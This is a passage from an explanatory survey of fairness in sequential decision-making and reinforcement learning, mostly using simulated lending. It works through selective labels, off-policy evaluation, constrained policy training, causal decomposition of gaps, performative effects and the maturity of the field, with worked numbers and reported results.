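Suppose the lender refuses 60% of group B and 20% of group A, and its predictions overestimate the repayment rate of refused applicants by 10 percentage points in B and 5 in A. These errors raise the estimated repayment rate by 0.6 × 10 = 6 points for all of B and 0.2 × 5 = 1 point for all of A. If half of each group would repay, the lender estimates 56% for B and 51% for A, a false gap of 5 points. If 50% of B and 55% of A would repay, the lender estimates 56% for both groups and misses a real gap of 5 points.

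For accuracy parity the sign reverses:

apparent gap = true gap − (r_B ε_B − r_A ε_A)

When the predictor wrongly expects a refused applicant to repay, the refusal looks like a mistake, so the same errors make the lender's accuracy look 6 points too low in B and 1 point too low in A. Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay, and the errors inflate the number of those people. If 50 of the 100 people in B would repay and the lender approves 36 of them, the true rate is 72%, but the errors raise the count from 50 to 56, which makes the rate look like 64%.

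In all three cases the distortion depends on the refusal rate multiplied by the predictor's error. The distortion can therefore be larger in a group that the lender usually refuses than in one it rarely refuses, even if the predictor is more accurate for the first group.

Under qualification or accuracy parity, the true gap stays within a tolerance ω if the apparent gap and the false gap are each within ω/2. At ω = 0.05, each may be at most 0.025, and the false gap in the example is twice that. The limits for equal opportunity are tighter and would be about 0.022 with the errors above.

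The lender can't check these conditions directly, because it doesn't know ε. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate ε from the predictor's errors on people whom the lender approved at some point during training. They weight these people so that, as a group, they resemble the people the lender now refuses. If applicants with a certain score make up 40% of those refused and 10% of those approved, each approved person with that score counts four times. This works only if every kind of applicant the lender might refuse had some chance of approval earlier. The estimate is less certain when the lender has approved fewer people or the weights are larger.

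Their guarantee limits ε only from above, so as written it doesn't cover underestimates. If the predictor underestimates repayment among refused applicants by 20 points, then ε = −0.20, which satisfies an upper limit of 0.01. The proof treats this upper limit as a limit on the error's size, but that would also require a matching lower limit. Underestimates matter in practice, since a lender may be refusing a group precisely because it underrates that group.

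### Learning without the labels

Valdrighi and colleagues built these ideas into an algorithm called SELLF. It extends PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that improves a policy in small steps. SELLF alternates between training the predictor on approved applicants and updating the policy. It penalises the policy when the apparent gap exceeds ω/2. It also penalises large weights, which pushes the lender to approve more of the kinds of people it usually refuses.

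In their lending simulation, a repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8, so a loan breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, as in the earlier examples. They compared SELLF with methods that measure fairness only among approved applicants, and with an "oracle" agent that knows the true gap. The oracle uses POCAR, an earlier fairness method based on PPO. The table gives the results for equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.05.

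| Method | Basis for measuring fairness | True gap | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 0.38 | 625 |
| POCAR | Approved applicants | 0.37 | 627 |
| ELBERT | Approved applicants | 0.30 | 630 |
| POCAR, oracle | All labels | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | Approved applicants and predictions | 0.03 | 246 |

ELBERT, Xu and colleagues' method based on long-term benefit rates, had almost nothing to correct because the gap it could measure was always zero. SELLF met the tolerance but earned about 60% less profit than PPO. It earned more than the oracle because it accepted riskier applicants, so the oracle's result isn't the best that a lender with full information could achieve. One variant of SELLF refused some applicants outright, which breaks the assumption that everyone has some chance of approval. It still kept the gap at 0.05 and made a profit of 326.

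The other tests were less favourable. In lending with qualification parity, every method ended with a gap of 0.42, including the oracle, so missing labels were not the main obstacle. In a simulation of admissions to a Brazilian exam-preparation programme, SELLF and the oracle both had a gap of 0.12, against 0.15 for PPO, and no method met the tolerance. SELLF did worse than PPO on accuracy parity in lending, with a gap of 0.07 against 0.04, possibly because it approved more people who later defaulted. In a simulated bail court, a competing method achieved perfect equal opportunity by refusing bail to everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues trained each algorithm only once and repeated only the deployment, so the results don't show how much the outcome depends on the training run.

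Without the second penalty, the largest weight rose above 150 in the disadvantaged group and reached about 10 in the other. The two groups were the same size in the simulation, so the difference came from how rarely the lender approved members of the disadvantaged group.

### Judging a new policy by an old one's records

SELLF can change whom it approves while it learns, but a bank or hospital often has only the records of its current policy and wants to know whether a new one would be fair before using it on anyone. Researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. They can answer most such questions about a classifier directly from a test set, but a sequence of loans would have gone differently under another policy, and the records don't show how. A simulator can fill in what would have happened, but only if someone supplies the dynamics, meaning how each decision affects what happens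 next.

Importance weighting avoids the need for a simulator. It gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For a person with state sₜ and decision aₜ at each step t, the weight is

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

A group's estimated return is the average of weight times total benefit across the group's records. This estimate is correct on average if the old policy had some chance of making every decision the new one would make. If a lender has always refused applicants who score below 650, its records can't show what would happen if it lent to applicants who score 600.

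Suppose the old lender tossed a coin for each application and the new one would approve everyone. The ratio is 2 for each approval and 0 for each refusal. Over 20 applications, a person approved every time gets a weight of 2²⁰, about a million, and everyone else gets zero. The weights average 1 for any number of steps H, but their variance is 2ᴴ − 1. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the squared error can grow like 2ᴴ. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Its estimates usually vary less, but it can still need on the order of 2ᴴ records to reduce the error by a constant factor.

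Small groups run out of usable records first. With the same two lenders, and records for 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, the expected numbers with a nonzero weight are as follows:

| Decisions per person | Weight of a usable record | Usable records in A | Usable records in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4,500 | 500 |
| 5 | 32 | 281 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

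Past discrimination makes this worse. If the old lender approved members of B only 10% of the time, B would have only one usable record left after three decisions, with a weight of 1,000. Good data on A can't compensate, because estimating the gap requires data on both groups. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns that an apparently large benefit in a small subgroup of patients may be noise, and recommends comparing high-confidence lower bounds instead of single estimates.

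*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposes weighting single steps instead of whole histories. The weight becomes a ratio of occupancy measures:

w(s, a) = d_new(s, a) / d_old(s, a)

If approvals at the middle score make up 2% of the old lender's steps and 10% of the new one's, each such step counts five times, however long the process lasts. The hard part is then estimating d_new, since the lender usually doesn't know the transition probabilities. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, with a finite horizon, weighting by visits can have a higher variance than weighting whole histories, and gives conditions under which it is lower. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that the weights still become large, and the estimates imprecise, if the new policy often goes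 where the old one rarely went.

Another approach combines weighting with a model that predicts returns. According to *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022), such "doubly robust" estimators benefit from the model's low variance and the weights' low bias. In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) use one to limit the gap between groups' average rewards while learning from stored data, though in a setting where decisions have no lasting effects. In *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) used patients' records over time from a programme for people on Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes. Their method improved fairness between subgroups, and its estimated value was similar to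 that of two other methods. These results are estimates from old records, with confidence intervals, and not outcomes of patients treated under the new policy.

### When the records favour the worse policy

An estimate can be correct on average and still favour the wrong policy most of the time. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (2017), Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill call a method of choosing between two policies fair if it picks the better one at least half the time. They point out that this differs from fairness between groups of people, but a method that fails their test could steer a lender or employer towards a discriminatory policy.

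In the simplest example, the old policy takes an action worth 0.1 in 90% of cases and an action worth 1 in the rest, while the new policy always takes the better action. A single record from the old policy has a 90% chance of showing the worse action, in which case the new policy's estimated value is 0 and the old policy's is 0.1. Otherwise, the new policy's estimate is 10. Its estimate averages 1, which is the correct value, but the comparison picks the old policy 90% of the time.

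Another example has a chain of ten states, like the one Jabbari and colleagues used to study fair exploration. Going left earns 1 and returns to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last state, where it earns 10 per step. The old policy chose between left and right by coin toss at each of 200 steps. Two new policies, one that goes left 99% of the time and one that goes right 99% of the time, are equally far from the old one. The right policy is far better, but with 1,000 records, ordinary importance weighting gave the left policy the higher estimate in about 60% of trials, and the weighted variant did so in about 95%. Coin tosses seldom lead to the end of the chain, so the records contain few of the large rewards. A lending policy that accepts early losses to build up borrowers' scores could look bad for the same reason if the old lender rarely approved anyone several times in a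 row.

Importance weighting can also favour policies that do well for people who leave early. Doroudi and colleagues simulated a process in which half the histories lasted 2 steps and half lasted 80. Policy X did well in the short histories and policy Y in the long ones. Running the policies gave median returns of 1.39 for X and 39.52 for Y, but the weighted estimates from old records were 0.98 and 0.01. The long histories had such small weights that they barely affected the estimates. If bad treatment makes people leave a service, this bias favours policies that drive them away.

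Doroudi and colleagues suggest making a separate estimate for each length of history and then combining them. This always picked the right policy in the example, where the length didn't depend on the policy. When it does, the right way to combine the estimates is unknown, and they offer only a rule of thumb. They also give an algorithm that outputs "No Fair Comparison" unless the largest possible weights are small enough for the number of records. To compare two policies with weights of up to 2²⁰, returns of up to 20 and a true difference of 1, it would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ records. They acknowledge that it would often output "No Fair Comparison".

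### Guarantees about delayed impact

The horizon matters less if each person faces one decision and the records include what happened to them later. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses such records to train a classifier. In its example, a bank knows each applicant's savings rate two years after the decision. The bank wants a new classifier that keeps the average savings rate in a disadvantaged group at least as high as under the old one. Unlike Liu and colleagues' model of lending, the method doesn't require a formula for how a loan affects the borrower.

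The algorithm, ELF, works in three steps:

- It splits the records in two and trains a candidate classifier on one part.
- On the other part, it estimates the group's average outcome under the candidate by importance weighting. If the old classifier had a 20% chance of making a certain prediction about someone and the candidate has a 50% chance, that person's outcome counts 2.5 times.
- It computes a confidence bound on the estimate, and returns the candidate only if even the unfavourable end of the bound meets the requirement. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

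Weber and colleagues prove that their method returns an unfair classifier with probability at most δ, which the user chooses. The proof assumes that the old classifier had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make, and that the world hasn't changed since the data was collected. They concede that the second assumption is awkward here, because long-term outcomes take years to collect. The proof also assumes that a given prediction about a given person has the same effect whichever classifier made it. Policy Q in the three-round lending example violates this assumption, because its benefits came from the whole group's low default rate.

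ELF was tested on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. The classifier predicted who would find a full-time job, and the fairness requirement was that neither Black nor White youth do worse than under the old classifier, with δ = 10% for each group. Over 500 trials, ELF never returned an unfair classifier. The methods that enforce static fairness, including Agarwal and colleagues', always failed the requirement for Black youth and often or always failed it for White youth. ELF needed at least 1,000 records to return a classifier, and with 4,096 it did so 91% of the time. At 1,000 records its accuracy was 83%, compared with over 90% for the other methods, but the difference shrank with more data.

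The personal records were real, but Weber and colleagues invented the delayed impact. In the main experiment, that impact was 0.9 times the prediction plus a small random amount whose average differed by race. A group's average impact therefore rose with the share of its members for whom the classifier predicted a job, so the requirement amounted to not lowering that share in either group. The experiment supports the statistical guarantee but doesn't test a case in which a favourable decision, such as a loan, helps some people and harms others. The requirement also compares each group with its own past, so it allows the gap between groups to grow.

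### Uncertainty that differs between groups

Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, classify the unknowns in such systems into six types, so that auditors can locate where each one enters. Applied to lending, they are:

| Type of uncertainty | What the lender doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Desired state | Which existing inequalities it should correct |
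| Representation | How far its data differ from the population it serves |
| Measurement | How well the recorded features capture what it wants to measure |
| Model | How close its model is to the best one |
| Prediction | How far the estimate for a particular applicant may be off |
| Feedback | What refused applicants would have done |

More data can reduce most of these uncertainties, but it cannot fully resolve feedback uncertainty. Nobody can observe whether a particular refused applicant would have repaid the loan, though lending to similar people gives some indication.

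Lee and colleagues illustrate prediction uncertainty with two loan applicants. Applicant A, from a privileged group, has a slightly higher predicted chance of repaying. Applicant B comes from a group with less data, so the range of plausible values is wider and overlaps with A's. Suppose the estimates are 82% ± 3 points for A and 80% ± 10 points for B, with errors that follow a bell curve. There is then about a 35% chance that B is the better risk. A lender who has one loan to give and compares only the two estimates always chooses A. Lee and colleagues propose choosing B in proportion to the probability that B is the better risk, so B would get the loan about 35% of the time.

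They also describe a rule that approves anyone whose range extends above the threshold. With a threshold of 86%, it approves B, whose chance could be as high as 90%, and refuses A, whose chance is at most 85%. Lee and colleagues distinguish such rules from affirmative action because the rules respond to uncertainty, not group membership. They argue that nobody should lose a loan because past exclusion left the lender with too little data about people like them.

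Lee and colleagues tested several strategies on simulated loan applicants with different kinds of bias in the data. One strategy, counterfactual utility maximisation, trains the model on estimated outcomes for refused applicants as well as actual outcomes for approved ones. When bias distorted the repayment labels, this strategy produced smaller gaps between the groups than the others did, and Lee and colleagues report that it reduced profit little or not at all. In their wider set of simulations, however, it was consistently the least profitable strategy. Its formulas also conflict, because the definition of utility counts refusing someone who would repay as a loss, while the training objective counts it as a gain. This makes it hard to tell what produced the result.

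No strategy was fairest under every kind of bias. When the data misrecorded one group's income, counterfactual utility maximisation was the least fair because its estimates for refused applicants relied on the same distorted figures.

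## Training large agents under fairness constraints

When there are too many states for the linear program, a lender can use a neural network, which takes in an applicant's record and gives a probability of approval. Training adjusts the network's many parameters in small steps, so it may miss the best policy.

Most methods for training such a network to be fair start from PPO, the algorithm that SELLF extends. In each round, PPO runs the current policy in a simulator and estimates the advantage A(s, a) of every decision over the policy's usual behaviour. It then moves the parameters in the direction

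average of A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

which makes decisions with a positive advantage more likely. PPO also caps the change. If the old policy approved an applicant with probability 50% and the cap is 20%, the round gives no credit for raising that probability above 60%. Designers can bring fairness into this process by changing the rewards, the advantages, the recorded decisions or what the learner observes.

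### Penalties in the reward

The simplest device subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the gap Δₜ between the groups exceeds a tolerance ω:

r′ₜ = rₜ − λ max(0, Δₜ − ω)

Whether a fairness penalty deters unfairness depends on its weight λ. Suppose favouring one group earns the lender an extra 0.30 per step and pushes the gap 0.05 above the tolerance. At λ = 2 the penalty is 0.10, which is less than the gain, but at λ = 10 it is 0.50, which is more. The penalty equals the gain at λ = 6, but a designer who doesn't know the figure of 0.30 can't work that out in advance. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, add that hand-set weights may build in questionable assumptions. A learner may also exploit a bad weight, for instance by collecting small, safe rewards and never doing the task.

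A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the weight during training, much as Agarwal and colleagues do for classifiers:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured gap − ω))

With η = 1, a gap that stays 0.05 above the tolerance takes 120 rounds to raise λ from 0 to 6, and the lender violates the constraint in every one. Once λ passes 6, the lender switches to fair lending. If the gap then drops below the tolerance, λ falls again and the lender switches back. The average gap over many rounds may be acceptable even though the policy in any one round may not be. Without a lottery over the policies from all the rounds, like the one Agarwal and colleagues use, the lender gets whichever policy the final round produced.

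As Yu and colleagues describe it, multiplier methods therefore guarantee that the policy satisfies the constraint if training converges, but the policy may violate it before then. With a neural network, neither the profit nor the gap is a convex function of the parameters, so training may not converge to a good policy. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard alternative, is designed to satisfy the constraint throughout training, but it takes longer and can still end with a poor policy.

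### Penalties in the advantage

Yu and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the advantage estimate:

A′ = β₀A + β₁ min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂ min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁)

The last term applies only when Δₜ is above ω. Suppose the tolerance ω is 0.05, the gap Δₜ is 0.12 and all three weights are 1. The middle term subtracts 0.07 from the advantage of every action the lender could take. The last term subtracts another 0.01 if the gap then grows to 0.13, and nothing if it shrinks to 0.11.

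The middle term is the same for approving and refusing, so in a plain policy gradient its effect cancels out on average. Apart from side effects of PPO's clipping, only the last term steers the policy toward fairer decisions, and it covers only one step ahead. A penalty in the reward becomes part of the return, so it can discourage a decision that widens the gap ten steps later, which a penalty added to the advantage can't do.

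The design comes from control theory, where engineers show that a system is stable by finding a measure of error that always decreases. Here a penalty only encourages the decrease, so nothing guarantees the gap will shrink. The designer still has to choose three weights and a tolerance.

Yu and colleagues compared this method with a reward penalty, CPO and rules designed by hand in three simulators:

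- **Finding incidents:** With six units of attention for five sites, both penalties did about equally well. With ten sites, the advantage penalty gave clearly higher reward and smaller gaps than the reward penalty. CPO was about as fair but took two to three times as long to train.
- **Lending:** The advantage penalty earned more than a rule that enforced equal opportunity with full knowledge of repayment rates, though that rule was fairer. CPO was among the fairest methods but failed to make a profit.
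- **Vaccination in a social network:** The two penalties were equally fair, and the reward penalty earned slightly more.

The advantage penalty was thus clearly better than the simpler reward penalty in only one setting.

### Changing the recorded decisions as well

A penalty can't guarantee the short-term fairness that Hu and colleagues want throughout training. They therefore combine an advantage penalty with "action massaging", which replaces some of the network's decisions before the learner trains on them. If the network picks action a, the method substitutes the action a′ that leaves the smallest short-term gap, provided that

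|π(a | s) − π(a′ | s)| < τ

At τ = 0.2, the method can turn an approval into a refusal if the network gave approval a probability of 55%, because the probabilities of approval and refusal differ by only 0.10, but not if it gave approval 70%, where they differ by 0.40. τ is meant to protect profit by limiting changes to decisions the network is unsure about. In the lending experiment, however, τ starts at zero and rises throughout training. It passes 0.5 after about 63 rounds and 0.99 by round 350, when the method can reverse almost any decision.

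The learner then trains on the altered decisions as if they were its own. For the long term, Hu and colleagues measure the distance between the groups' credit-score distributions and adjust the advantage as follows:

| | Distance shrinks | Distance grows |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term gap within tolerance | Bonus | No change |
| Short-term gap above tolerance | No change | Penalty |

Reducing the distance between the groups' score distributions provably makes later decisions easier to equalise. If the distributions are a distance d apart, and a lender's approval probability changes by at most L per score point, then approval rates differ by at most L × d. With L = 0.1 and d = 1.5, the difference is at most 15 percentage points. A similar bound for equal opportunity also assumes that the groups have equal repayment rates. Neither bound guarantees that the algorithm will bring the distributions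 close together.

In the lending simulator, the new method kept narrowing the difference between the groups' credit scores. Under Yu and colleagues' advantage penalty, that difference grew and ended up larger than under any other learner. Their method penalised gaps in approval rates among repayers, and it reduced those gaps but not the difference in credit scores. Both methods kept the short-term gap below 0.1, and all the learners earned similar rewards.

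### Changing what the learner sees

A regulator may want a lender to become fair without rewriting its learning algorithm. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, change the rewards and observations so that an ordinary learner comes out fair. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two situations behave under a policy. If x and y each consist of a state and a group, then

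d(x, y) = |R(x) − R(y)| + γ × (distance between what follows x and what follows y)

where R is the average reward under the policy. The expected returns from x and y can't differ by more than d(x, y), so bringing d close to zero brings the returns close together. The method, called Bisimulator, repeats these steps:

- It runs the current policy and pairs applicants who hold similar ranks within their own groups, since the groups' scores may hardly overlap.
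- It learns a correction to the reward that makes the rewards from paired applicants more alike.
- It adjusts how scores appear to the lender, for example by recording a larger increase when a member of the disadvantaged group repays. The true scores and repayment chances stay the same.
- It trains the policy with any standard algorithm.

The theorem covers the lender's reward after the correction but not the applicants' benefit, so experiments are needed to test whether the actual lending is fair. The table shows results from a lending simulation with 10,000 decisions per run, averaged over ten training runs.

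| Method | Lender's return | Repayers approved, advantaged group | Repayers approved, disadvantaged group | Distance between credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,869 | 95% | 42% | 3.02 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3,440 | 94% | 72% | 2.52 |
| Advantage penalty | 3,366 | 87% | 84% | 2.31 |
| ELBERT | 3,636 | 100% | 98% | 2.28 |
| Bisimulator | 3,583 | 100% | 100% | 2.24 |
| Bisimulator, reward correction only | 3,568 | 100% | 100% | 2.22 |

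Bisimulator's return was about 7% lower than PPO's. It did about as well as ELBERT, and adding observation changes to the reward correction made no measurable difference. A lender can't know in advance who will repay, so approving every repayer means approving practically everyone with a realistic chance of repaying. Fairness therefore reduced return only slightly because such generous lending stays profitable in the simulator.

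Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues have no proof that training converges, because the metric and the policy depend on each other. The usual version of the metric also compares only average rewards, as *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, so it misses some differences between states. For example, there would be no difference in immediate reward under this metric between a state where both actions earn 0.5 and one where the policy chooses with equal probability between actions that earn 1 and 0.

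### Which part of a gap the policy causes

All these methods treat a gap as one number, although some of it may have arisen without the lender. The causal measure of long-term unfairness that Hu and Zhang use leaves out "explainable" effects, which run through legitimate features that only outside forces change. It compares the chance of approval at a later time t* under the influence that membership of each group has had through earlier decisions:

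P(approval at t* | influence of A) − P(approval at t* | influence of B)

This quantity is hard to optimise because the policy's probabilities at successive steps multiply together. Hu and Zhang instead train a model, use their causal graph to predict how deploying it would change the population, retrain on the predicted population, and repeat. They analyse when this process converges. Even if it converges to a policy that suits the population it creates, that policy may be far from the best one.

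*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, by Lear and Zhang, splits the gap in how much the groups' qualifications improve. It compares the actual policy with two hypothetical ones. The first refuses everyone. Under the second, people move between states as they would under the actual policy, but each step counts only the improvement they would have had after a refusal. In an invented example, the average gains in credit score are as follows:

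| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Second hypothetical policy | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Refusing everyone | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct effect (first row minus second) | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Delayed effect (second row minus third) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Effect of the environment (third row) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The policy is responsible for six of the eight points, and the other two would have appeared without any lending.

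The delayed part of the gap covers only changes that would happen anyway but affect people differently because of where the policy has put them. If scores never change after a refusal, as in most of the lending examples so far, both hypothetical policies give zero and the whole gap counts as direct, even when an early loan helps someone get a later one.

Lear and Zhang train the lender with a penalty on the square of the total gap, so the lender must also compensate for the part of the gap it didn't cause. In simulations with repayment rates estimated from two loan datasets, this produced smaller gaps in improvement than PPO, the advantage penalty or the long-term part of Hu and colleagues' method. Training changed the direct effect much more than the delayed one. The delayed effect existed only because the simulator included random drift in credit scores, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

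They also tested an added condition called benefit fairness, which gives people who would gain equally from a loan the same chance of getting one. This condition can conflict with removing the direct effect. Suppose a loan would raise the scores of half of group A and a quarter of group B by 10 points and do nothing for everyone else. Approving everyone who would gain and no one else satisfies benefit fairness, but it raises A's mean score by 5 points and B's by 2.5. The conflict disappears if the groups have the same distribution of potential gains. In the experiments, adding the condition tended to reduce the lender's profit.

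### When the policy changes who applies

In the methods so far, the designer assumes that people respond to individual decisions in a fixed way. *Simulating Eutopia* studies a lender whose policy also affects who applies. It uses a performative MDP, in which the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in force:

P(s′ | s, a) becomes P_π(s′ | s, a)

If a lender keeps refusing one group, its members apply less often, and the lender gets less of the data it needs to serve them well. According to the study, adding the application rate to the state wouldn't solve this, because a lender can't observe that rate directly and learns nothing about a group that has stopped applying. In the simulator, though, applications depend on wealth and past approvals, and the network receives each group's application rate as an input. An ordinary MDP with a large enough state could therefore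 describe the simulator too.

The simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on American census data. Men start slightly richer. The simulation works as follows:

- A group applies more often when it is richer than average and when its members have recently received loans.
- The lender earns 18% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole amount on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of about 15%. That is also the population's average.
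- A borrower who repays gains 17% of the loan. A borrower who defaults loses nothing.
- The learner trains for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps, then lends for another 3,000 while it continues to learn. Wealth carries over between episodes.

Since a loan never hurts a borrower, the simulator leaves out the harm from overlending that Liu and colleagues described.

The study compares an ordinary policy-gradient learner with a performative one, which also calculates how a change in its policy would alter later wealth and applications. Both are trained for profit and one of six fairness goals. Three goals apply to the groups' mean wealth and three to their approval rates among creditworthy applicants. For each measure, the goals are a small gap between groups, a high minimum and a high total. A multiplier on the fairness goal rises while the goal is unmet and falls once it is met. The table gives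 the performative learner's results, averaged over ten runs, with money in units of $1,000.

| Fairness goal | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth growth divided by women's | Never received a loan (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 | Not given |
| Approval rates: small gap | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 | 24%, 21% |
| Approval rates: high minimum | 6.71 | 208 | 1.23 | 26%, 15% |
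| Approval rates: high total | 6.76 | 535 | 1.78 | 25%, 17% |
| Wealth: small gap | 1.30 | 72 | 1.06 | 0%, 0% |
| Wealth: small gap, fixed multiplier | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 | 1%, 1% |
| Wealth: high minimum | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 | 0%, 0% |
| Wealth: high total | 4.72 | 1,956 | 0.14 | 6%, 0% |

### Constraints that go slack and multipliers that swing

Under equal opportunity (second row), the learner soon brought the gap in approval rates below the limit of 0.10, and the multiplier began to fall. At a gap of 0.02, for example, the update lowers the multiplier by 0.08 per episode, so it drops from its starting value of 0.5 to almost zero in seven episodes. In the experiment it reached its minimum within 40 episodes and mostly stayed there, which left the lender maximizing only profit. Men were richer and applied more, so they ended up with four times as many applications and loans as women. The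 constraint compared approval rates only among applicants, so it did not help women who had stopped applying. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked early and then fell to 1.8%.

The wealth gap kept reopening, so the constraint on it did not become slack. Its multiplier rose to the maximum of 10 by episode 545, then swung between that value and its minimum for the rest of the run. The lender kept the gap small by approving about three quarters of all applications, but it made only 17% of the profit it could earn without a fairness goal.

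The study's main result, that a lender can equalise wealth and keep about two thirds of the maximum profit, comes from fixing the multiplier at 1.87, which turns the method back into a simple penalty with a hand-set weight. The value came from the point where the multipliers for the two small-gap goals crossed during earlier training, and nothing suggests that it would suit another population. With this weight, the lender approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's, chose safer borrowers, and gave the groups similar numbers of loans. But it spread the loans within each group less evenly than the lender with the swinging multiplier did.

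The other wealth goals worked badly. The high-minimum goal, which was meant to protect the poorer group, produced the largest gap in the table. Women overtook men early on, applied more often as they became richer, and ended up with ten times as many loans per person.

### How much depends on the simulator

*Simulating Eutopia* concludes that learners need to account for their effect on the population. Its ordinary policy-gradient learner did much worse than its performative learner and approved almost everyone under five of the six goals. But the comparison favours the performative learner, which trained in an environment that responded to its decisions and could use a simplified model of that response. The ordinary learner's environment reset wealth after every episode. Under the small-wealth-gap goal, Soft Actor-Critic, another ordinary algorithm, earned 5.26 million with a gap of 8, beating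 the performative learner on both measures. It did so by approving roughly the safer half of each group, and it largely ignored most of the other goals.

The wealth gaps are also small partly because the study averages each group's wealth over the ten runs before comparing the groups, so a run in which men end ahead can offset one in which women do. For the learner with the adjustable multiplier, this method gives a gap of 72, but the average gap within a run was 252.

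That figure depended heavily on the simulator's settings. Doubling the effect of loans on wealth and later applications raised the average gap to 1,201, though it stayed small in some runs. Doubling the initial distance between the groups raised the average gap to 673 and cut profit by 55%. These tests used the adjustable multiplier, so they don't show whether the fixed value of 1.87 would have done better.

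## How far fair reinforcement learning lags behind fair supervised learning

Surveys tend to describe fair reinforcement learning as immature. Reuel and Ma (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, call researchers' understanding of it nascent, and Gohar and colleagues say reinforcement learning methods often need too much data for real use. Fair reinforcement learning is only slightly behind fair supervised learning in agreed definitions, which neither field has, but much further behind in shared data and ready-made software.

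### Definitions

Reuel and Ma catalogue eight families of definitions and find them highly inconsistent, partly because researchers borrowed many of them from other fields. Engineers who share out network capacity, for example, use α-fair utility, which gives each user with return x the score

U(x) = x^(1 − α)/(1 − α), or log x if α = 1

and adds up the scores. At α = 0 this is the plain sum of returns. At α = 1 it ranks policies as Nash welfare does, and as α grows it approaches minimum welfare. Returns of 9 and 2 therefore beat returns of 4 and 4 at α = 1, but lose to them at α = 2, by −0.61 to −0.50. Researchers who work on teams of agents often use the coefficient of variation instead, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by their mean. Lower values count as fairer, so this measure prefers returns of 4 and 4 to returns of 9 and 5, although the second pair is better for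 both users. α-fair utility never does that.

Several of these definitions don't concern groups of people. In traffic-light control the "users" may be roads, and in a data centre they may be queues at network switches. Reuel and Ma add that researchers often choose a definition arbitrarily, because nobody has a structured way to pick one for a given problem. They also point out that machine learning as a whole has no agreed definition of fairness and probably never will. But supervised learning has the advantage of a short list of standard definitions, along with theorems about when they conflict.

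Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, found relatively few fairness definitions that fit an MDP. They also describe harm that comes from how the MDP is designed. In their example, a power company sets prices and cuts off neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. If the MDP allows only a low and a high price, customers pay too much whenever a normal price would have been best. If it lumps neighbourhoods together, the company cuts off people it could have kept supplied. A parity constraint can't detect this harm because it only compares policies that the MDP allows.

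### Guarantees

In 2022 the theory was mostly about bandits, where decisions have no lasting effects. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) list 17 notable performance bounds, but only two, from Jabbari and colleagues and from Wen and colleagues, are for MDPs. The survey also notes that hardly any of the work it covers proves a matching lower bound, so it is hard to tell whether a better algorithm is possible.

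Deng, Satija, Yin, Eaton and Song, each with colleagues, have since proved guarantees for processes in which decisions affect what happens next. But most of these results require either dynamics that are linear in known features or a list of all the states, and the neural-network methods that handle the largest problems generally don't guarantee that the trained policy is fair.

Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for classifiers doesn't depend on the number of possible applicants. However, it assumes that each round of training finds the best classifier for the current penalties, which may not be true for a neural network. Supervised learning is therefore clearly ahead in theory, but it too loses some of its guarantees on large models.

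### Data and software

A benchmark for a classifier needs only a table of people and their labels, but one for a lending policy must also include what happens after each decision, including decisions that no lender in the data made. Researchers therefore rely on simulators and often choose the dynamics themselves, as Liu et al. and Wen et al. did.

Xu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both tested their methods on the same simulations of lending, vaccination and the search for incidents. But Gohar and colleagues still list benchmarks for the long-term trade-off between fairness and utility among the field's open needs. They compare 15 representative works on long-term fairness, name an application for only two, and classify only six as having decisions that affect the environment. They also find that most research considers one attribute at a time, such as gender or age, and that the definitions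 apply only to tabular data, not to images or language. Eaton and colleagues have since addressed the single-attribute limitation in theory, with algorithms for overlapping groups.

Developers can find a ready-made version of Agarwal and colleagues' method for fair supervised learning in the toolkit AIF360, whereas code for sequential fairness usually accompanies a single paper.

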